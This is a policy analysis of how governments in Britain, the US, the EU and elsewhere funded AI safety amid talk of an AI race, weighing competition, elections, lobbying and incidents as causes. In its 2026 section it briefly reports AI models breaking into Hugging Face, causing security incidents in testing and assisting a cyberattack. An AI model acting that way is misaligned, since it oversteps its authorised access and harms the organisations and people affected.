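The best-known cross-country comparisons date from 2024, and all of them count AI safety institutes' budgets rather than safety's share of public AI money. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the Centre for Future Generations, lists £100 million for Britain, $10 million for the United States, €46.5 million for the EU, C$50 million over five years for Canada and S$50 million for Singapore. Japan's and France's budgets were unclear. The Centre, a European think tank then called the International Center for Future Generations, collected the figures in about September 2024.

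These sums cover different periods. Singapore's was a grant from 2022, and the think tank didn't know how much was left. In its table, the think tank also lists Britain's £100 million as "secured until 2030", but in the text it calls that sum an initial investment and reports a separate government promise to maintain the institute's yearly funding until then.

The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) used those figures to argue that Congress should give the American institute more money. The group, which lobbied for AI safety laws, found that the United States had announced the least of the five. It admitted that the American budget was "middling at best" on a yearly basis, a much weaker result than the title suggests. It assumed that the EU's money would last five years. It also compared the budgets with private investment in AI, where the United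 States leads by a wide margin. That comparison gives some indication of how much industry each institute has to keep up with, but it doesn't show how governments divided their own budgets.

A third tally, CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), described "strong similarities in funding and staff size". The Washington think tank put most budgets near $10 million a year and staff at the more established institutes at 20 to 30. The Centre for Future Generations had found large disparities among much the same institutes. Much of the disagreement arises because CSIS compared yearly budgets and the Centre compared announced totals.

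CSIS also reports, from unnamed sources, that the British institute's budget was about £50 million a year in late 2024, before the turn to growth, a figure missing from official British tables. If that is right, the £60 million planned for 2026–27, though a cut from the year before, is still more than the institute had under the earlier policy. The estimate is weak evidence because it is rounded and its sources can't be checked.

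*Breaking Down Global Government Spending on AI* (2024), from the trade publication AIwire, lists government spending on AI in several countries, which can serve as the denominator for safety's share. The EU's €4 billion comes from this article, which describes the money as both public and private. The article's US total, $3.3 billion, is for 2022. The institute's $10 million is 0.3 percent of that, but the two figures are two years apart. The article's total for India, 74 billion rupees, doesn't match the 104 billion that India's cabinet approved and may be wrong.

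Nobody seems to have published a similar tally for 2025 or 2026. The OECD published work on public AI investment in that period, but it has no category for safety.

### Money that the shares miss

Salaries are probably the largest omission from the EU figures. The AI Office has 72 people in its safety and regulation teams. At an assumed €150,000 each, they would cost about €11 million a year, more than three times the yearly value of the evaluation contracts. Other enforcement costs are spread across national authorities, few of which report their AI costs separately.

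General research budgets also fund safety work. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research, has a program on mathematical assurances for advanced AI that isn't included in the institute's £240 million. UK Research and Innovation plans to spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. It will spend part of this on DSIT's behalf, so the £1.6 billion may overlap with the £2 billion. With no overlap, the institute's share of British AI money would be 5.5 percent instead of 9. But some of the £1.6 billion may also pay for safety research, which would raise the share by an unknown amount.

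Secret programs could matter even more. Britain's intelligence agencies share a budget of about £5 billion a year, which the Spending Review doesn't break down. If they spent 1 percent of it on testing AI systems, that would be £50 million, nearly as much as the institute receives. The American figures don't break down intelligence spending either.

### Does a falling share mean neglect?

Safety's share can fall even when safety funding isn't cut, because data centers cost so much more than evaluators. The £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer would fund the British institute for more than twelve years. Including the supercomputer in the total lowers safety's 2025 share from 12 to 9 percent.

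Critics can reply that risk grows with the capability being bought, so keeping the safety budget steady would be neglectful. This argument is good where public money pays for more capable models or for using them in hospitals and welfare offices, but weaker for much of the spending in these totals. For example, the £2 billion in Britain's plan includes £48 million for university courses and scholarships, which add little work for people who test models for dangerous abilities.

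The reply also depends on the assumption that public spending determines how much there is to test. Most of the models that Britain's institute examines come from American companies, which train them with their own money, so a new model from OpenAI adds to the institute's work even in a year when Britain buys no computers. This makes the Center for AI Policy's use of private investment more defensible than it first looks. A safety budget that stayed at 12 percent of public AI money could still fall behind if companies' spending grew faster than the government's.

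## Did competition cause the changes?

Competition probably helped weaken binding rules on AI, but there is little sign that it reduced funding for testing models. In the United States, where officials talk most about a race, the change of president explains the timing of the changes better than the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek does. In 2026, when the rivalry was as strong as ever, Britain announced its largest increase in safety funding.

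### Four ways to displace safety

The simplest way competition could have caused the changes is by leading officials to cut safety funding to pay for promoting AI. Safety budgets should then have fallen as promotion budgets rose, and the clearest evidence would be a single decision that did both. Only Britain comes close to this pattern, and the £9 million it planned to cut from the AI Security Institute could hardly have paid for the much larger increase in promotion. Canada increased funding for both, and the Trump administration's 2027 request proposed more money for evaluation but cuts to most of the rest of the agency responsible for it.

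Political attention is also limited, and a minister who spends the week on data centers has less time for a safety bill. If limited attention caused the changes, safety would disappear from speeches and lists of priorities even where its budget survived. Britain in 2025 fits this pattern well, since the prime minister and technology secretary did not mention the institute in their forewords to the progress report on the growth plan.

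Governments may also loosen their rules because they fear that companies will leave or fall behind. If so, duties on companies should weaken most where a government has a domestic company to protect. France is the clearest case. In 2022, as Kraus recounts, it proposed that the EU's AI Act cover general-purpose models. Eighteen months later, it joined Germany and Italy in asking for voluntary self-regulation, so that Europeans could take part in "the global race of AI". In between, the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral".

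In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive suggested that the company might leave the EU, but the EU still adopted binding duties for developers like OpenAI. When it weakened the AI Act in 2026, it did not change those duties, whereas fear of losing the developers would have led it to weaken them.

In the last mechanism, governments recast safety as security. In a commentary for ORF Middle East, Siddharth Yadav argues that security suits governments that want to act quickly, because they can apply existing cybersecurity and data protection rules, while safety rules may take years of consultation. If so, work on accidents and loss of control should shrink, since neither involves an attacker. But the British institute kept working on loss of control under its new name. The explanation fits the American center better, since its new remit doesn't mention loss of control.

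### A model of the race

A small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps to explain why rules suffered more than testing budgets. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

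A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable any of them is. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, improves its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, it also adds ε/n to its risk of causing a disaster. The teams settle at the safety level where the gain and the loss balance, s = µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, no team gains by lowering its safety, so every team chooses complete safety.

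The table applies the model's formulas to a case in which µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, more enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and in most versions, adding more teams does too. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities. The leading team can then take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the second, so it takes almost none when the two are nearly level.

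This implies that DeepSeek should have made American companies and officials less careful, because a strong Chinese model showed that their lead was smaller than many had thought. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same logic in 2024 to argue for racing, since a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that such a country would do so. They point out that the Trump administration has sought dominance while showing little concern about whether a superintelligent system would share human goals.

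The teams in the model are developers, though, and every precaution slows them down. A government can fund an evaluation institute without slowing any company down, but a duty to report, test or wait might slow companies. The model therefore gives a reason to expect weaker duties from governments, but hardly any reason to expect smaller testing budgets. This is close to what happened in the United States, Britain and Australia.

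A government could also respond to a race that its rival isn't running. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from those of talking about one, and includes cutting corners on safety and governance among the dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the strong version of the race with China largely a fiction and said that the real race is mostly between American companies, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Rendall and colleagues also find it far from clear that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, any weakening of the rules may have come from the belief in a race, which companies and politicians can encourage.

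### Before and after DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia suffered a record stock market loss. Several of the changes that commentators attribute to competition had already happened.

| Change | Date | Compared with DeepSeek's release |
|---|---|---|
| China narrows its draft rules for chatbots | July 2023 | 18 months before |
| France, Germany and Italy oppose binding duties for general-purpose models | November 2023 | 14 months before |
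| Britain publishes its growth plan for AI | 13 January 2025 | A week before |
| Trump revokes Biden's AI order | 20 January 2025 | The same day |
| Britain renames its institute, and the EU announces the withdrawal of its AI liability law | February 2025 | About a month after |
| Britain sets its institute's budget for four years | June 2025 | Five months after |
| The European Commission proposes delaying parts of the AI Act | November 2025 | Ten months after |

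The revocation of Biden's order shows that a later event can become the official reason for a decision. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 proved Trump right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But the Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its platform of July 2024, six months before R1 gave Sacks a stronger argument for doing so.

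The changes after January 2025 fit the theory better, but they don't prove it. The EU's liability law had already stalled, and Kraus notes that France was questioning it well before Trump's election. Britain had chosen to prioritize growth before DeepSeek drew wide attention outside the industry.

There was also a competitive shock before DeepSeek. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. The French turn of 2023 may well have been a response to that. But ChatGPT also frightened governments into holding the Bletchley summit. It made them more worried about both AI and missing out on it, so we can't use the timing to separate the two effects.

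Even where the timing of a change fits competition as the cause, the motive can be unclear. Abiri interprets China's easing of its chatbot rules in 2023 as a way to give Chinese companies an edge, while the Carnegie Endowment's researchers link it to the economic slump after the lockdowns. A government will often loosen the same rules whether it wants to revive its economy or win an AI race.

### Did the countries that talked most of winning cut most?

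If competition drove the cuts, the governments with the strongest competitive ambitions should have cut most. They didn't.

| Country | Competitive aim | Money for evaluation | Duties on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Global AI dominance" | Flat, then a much larger request | Reporting duty ended |
| China | World leadership by 2030 | Unknown | Content rules kept, mostly voluntary guidance on catastrophic risks |
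| South Korea | One of the top three AI powers | No separate figure | New law, but no fines for at least a year |
| Canada | "AI advantage" | Extra money in 2026 | Bill lapsed |
| Britain | Growth and British-controlled AI | Cut planned in 2025, large increase announced in 2026 | Promised law never introduced |
| Australia | Mostly adoption and productivity | New institute | Proposed guardrails dropped |

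Britain planned the clearest cut, although its ministers spoke more about growth than about beating a rival. Australia followed its Productivity Commission's advice to drop its guardrails. The table does not support the idea that governments that talk more about competition spend less on safety, but six countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody has measured how much each government talks about competition.

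Biden's officials believed in an AI race with China as firmly as Trump's do. Axios reported in January 2025 that their every move "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". They tried to win by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but they also required developers to report on their largest models. Trump's administration dropped that requirement. Since both administrations believed in the race, something else must explain the change in policy.

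A country can compete with a dangerous rival and still set safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an older example from the nuclear arms race, when Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs, developed formal limits on acceptable risk. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people.

### Elections and party politics

The change of president is the best single explanation for the American changes. It came directly before them, and the winning party had already announced the main change. Many Republicans also dislike the word "safety" for reasons unrelated to China. Kraus reports that in April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with Biden-era censorship about race and gender. This dislike helps explain why the administration wanted diversity and misinformation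 removed from the federal guide to AI risk.

Party politics is a weaker explanation elsewhere. Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the most powerful models, then let the promise lapse. In Colorado, the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a major AI law in 2024 and a year later supported a federal ban on such state laws.

Elections and competition partly overlap as causes. Cruz also argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. After voters replaced the government, the new one cited China to justify much of what it did.

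### General cuts

Some losses came from cuts unrelated to AI. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. Rendall and colleagues, citing a Vox article, write that this meant dismissing most of the federal staff who worked on AI, including AI safety. NIST's figures for its own AI posts don't show a loss on that scale, though they may understate departures. The team was trying to shrink the government, and losing AI specialists would not help the US compete in AI.

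In Britain, general austerity is a poor explanation, since the science department's total research budget grew in the year of the planned cut.

### Company lobbying

Companies had an interest in weaker rules, and they cited competition with China to argue for them. In 2024, Californian legislators considered a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI's response mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman has since raised over $100 million.

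The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded think tanks that promoted export controls under Biden, so Transformer has a stake in this story. But the companies' lobbying submissions are public.

Lobbying also explains why testing survived. According to Abiri, OpenAI and Google asked for federal protection from state laws, but OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed that federal agencies develop the ability to assess powerful systems quickly. America's AI Action Plan combined less regulation, pressure on the states, and voluntary tests, which was close to what the companies had requested. The race model predicts the same outcome, so the outcome can't show whether officials feared China or listened to companies, and quite possibly they did both.

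### Doubts about the warnings

Governments may also have cared less about safety because the warnings of 2023 no longer convinced them. The best evidence again comes from the United States, where Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that human-level AI was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. An official who believes this has little reason to pay for research on controlling such systems. Public optimism about the benefits of AI products also rose between 2022 and 2024, by 10 percent in France and Germany and by 4 percent in the United States, according to Ipsos polls that Kraus cites.

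But doubt about the dangers can't have been widespread in the administration. Its plan recommended research on AI control and tests of whether AI could help people make weapons, which would make little sense if officials had dismissed the dangers entirely. British ministers never said the warnings were wrong, and in 2025 they still cited the risks of the most advanced systems as a reason to have an institute.

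### The end of the founding phase

New institutions need money for hiring and equipment, and their budgets often stop growing once they have both. If that happened in Britain, the British figures would look less like neglect. The science department's stated aim of maintaining the institute's current operations is consistent with this explanation.

The explanation is plausible but nearly untested. It would fit a flat budget better than a cut, and no British minister has given it as a reason. The American center had no expensive founding phase, because Congress has never raised its original ceiling. The British increase of October 2026 also suggests that the institute's size was never settled.

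### Safety spending under pressure in 2026

Competition did not ease in 2026. Rendall and colleagues, citing a newspaper report from September, quote Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If competition alone caused the changes, safety should have continued to lose priority.

Several governments tightened oversight or spent more, some of them after new models had caused problems. Britain is the clearest example. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models were also involved in security incidents during testing, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the incidents put pressure on governments to act. Britain announced its AI security package three months after the Hugging Face break-in.

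Incidents don't explain every increase. The American order on testing models for cyber risks dates from early June, so the July break-in can't have caused it. A likelier reason is worry about what new models could already do, since the order deals only with cyber abilities. Canada also promised its institute more money in June, before the break-in. The EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models in August because legislators had chosen that date two years earlier. Its new ban on nonconsensual AI-generated sexual images did follow an incident, the Grok scandal.

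Even in Britain, the incidents are not the only possible cause. Andy Burnham had become prime minister that summer, and a new government might have spent more on safety anyway. The government also justified the new security money partly on competitive grounds. HM Treasury wrote that the economic benefits of AI depended on resilience to cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled threats", and that the package would give investors confidence to build in Britain. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the country could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

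On 30 November, Burnham went further and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also spoke of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry a week earlier. The AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

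These events rule out the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, that competition alone is enough to push safety out. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that competition keeps governments from setting binding limits. Companies can still decline to take part in the American tests, and Britain still has no bill. Governments responded to the incidents mostly with money and tests, which put their companies at little competitive disadvantage. The EU does impose duties on frontier developers, but it adopted them in 2024.

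### What the public record leaves open

Nobody outside the British government knows how much the institute asked for before the 2025 Spending Review. If it asked for more than £60 million a year and lost the difference to a computing project, the published budget would not show it.

The dropped British law is just as hard to explain. Ministers may have feared American retaliation, or worried that companies would stop giving the institute early access to their models. They may also have listened to lobbyists or run out of parliamentary time. No minister has publicly given a reason, and Britain normally keeps cabinet papers closed for 20 years.

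American officials have given many reasons for the changes, nearly all of them about China, but it is hard to know which ones they believed. When a company tells the White House that a rule will help China, and an official then repeats this as the reason for dropping the rule, the official may believe it or may just find it convenient. Published strategies can't show which is true, though notes of their meetings might.
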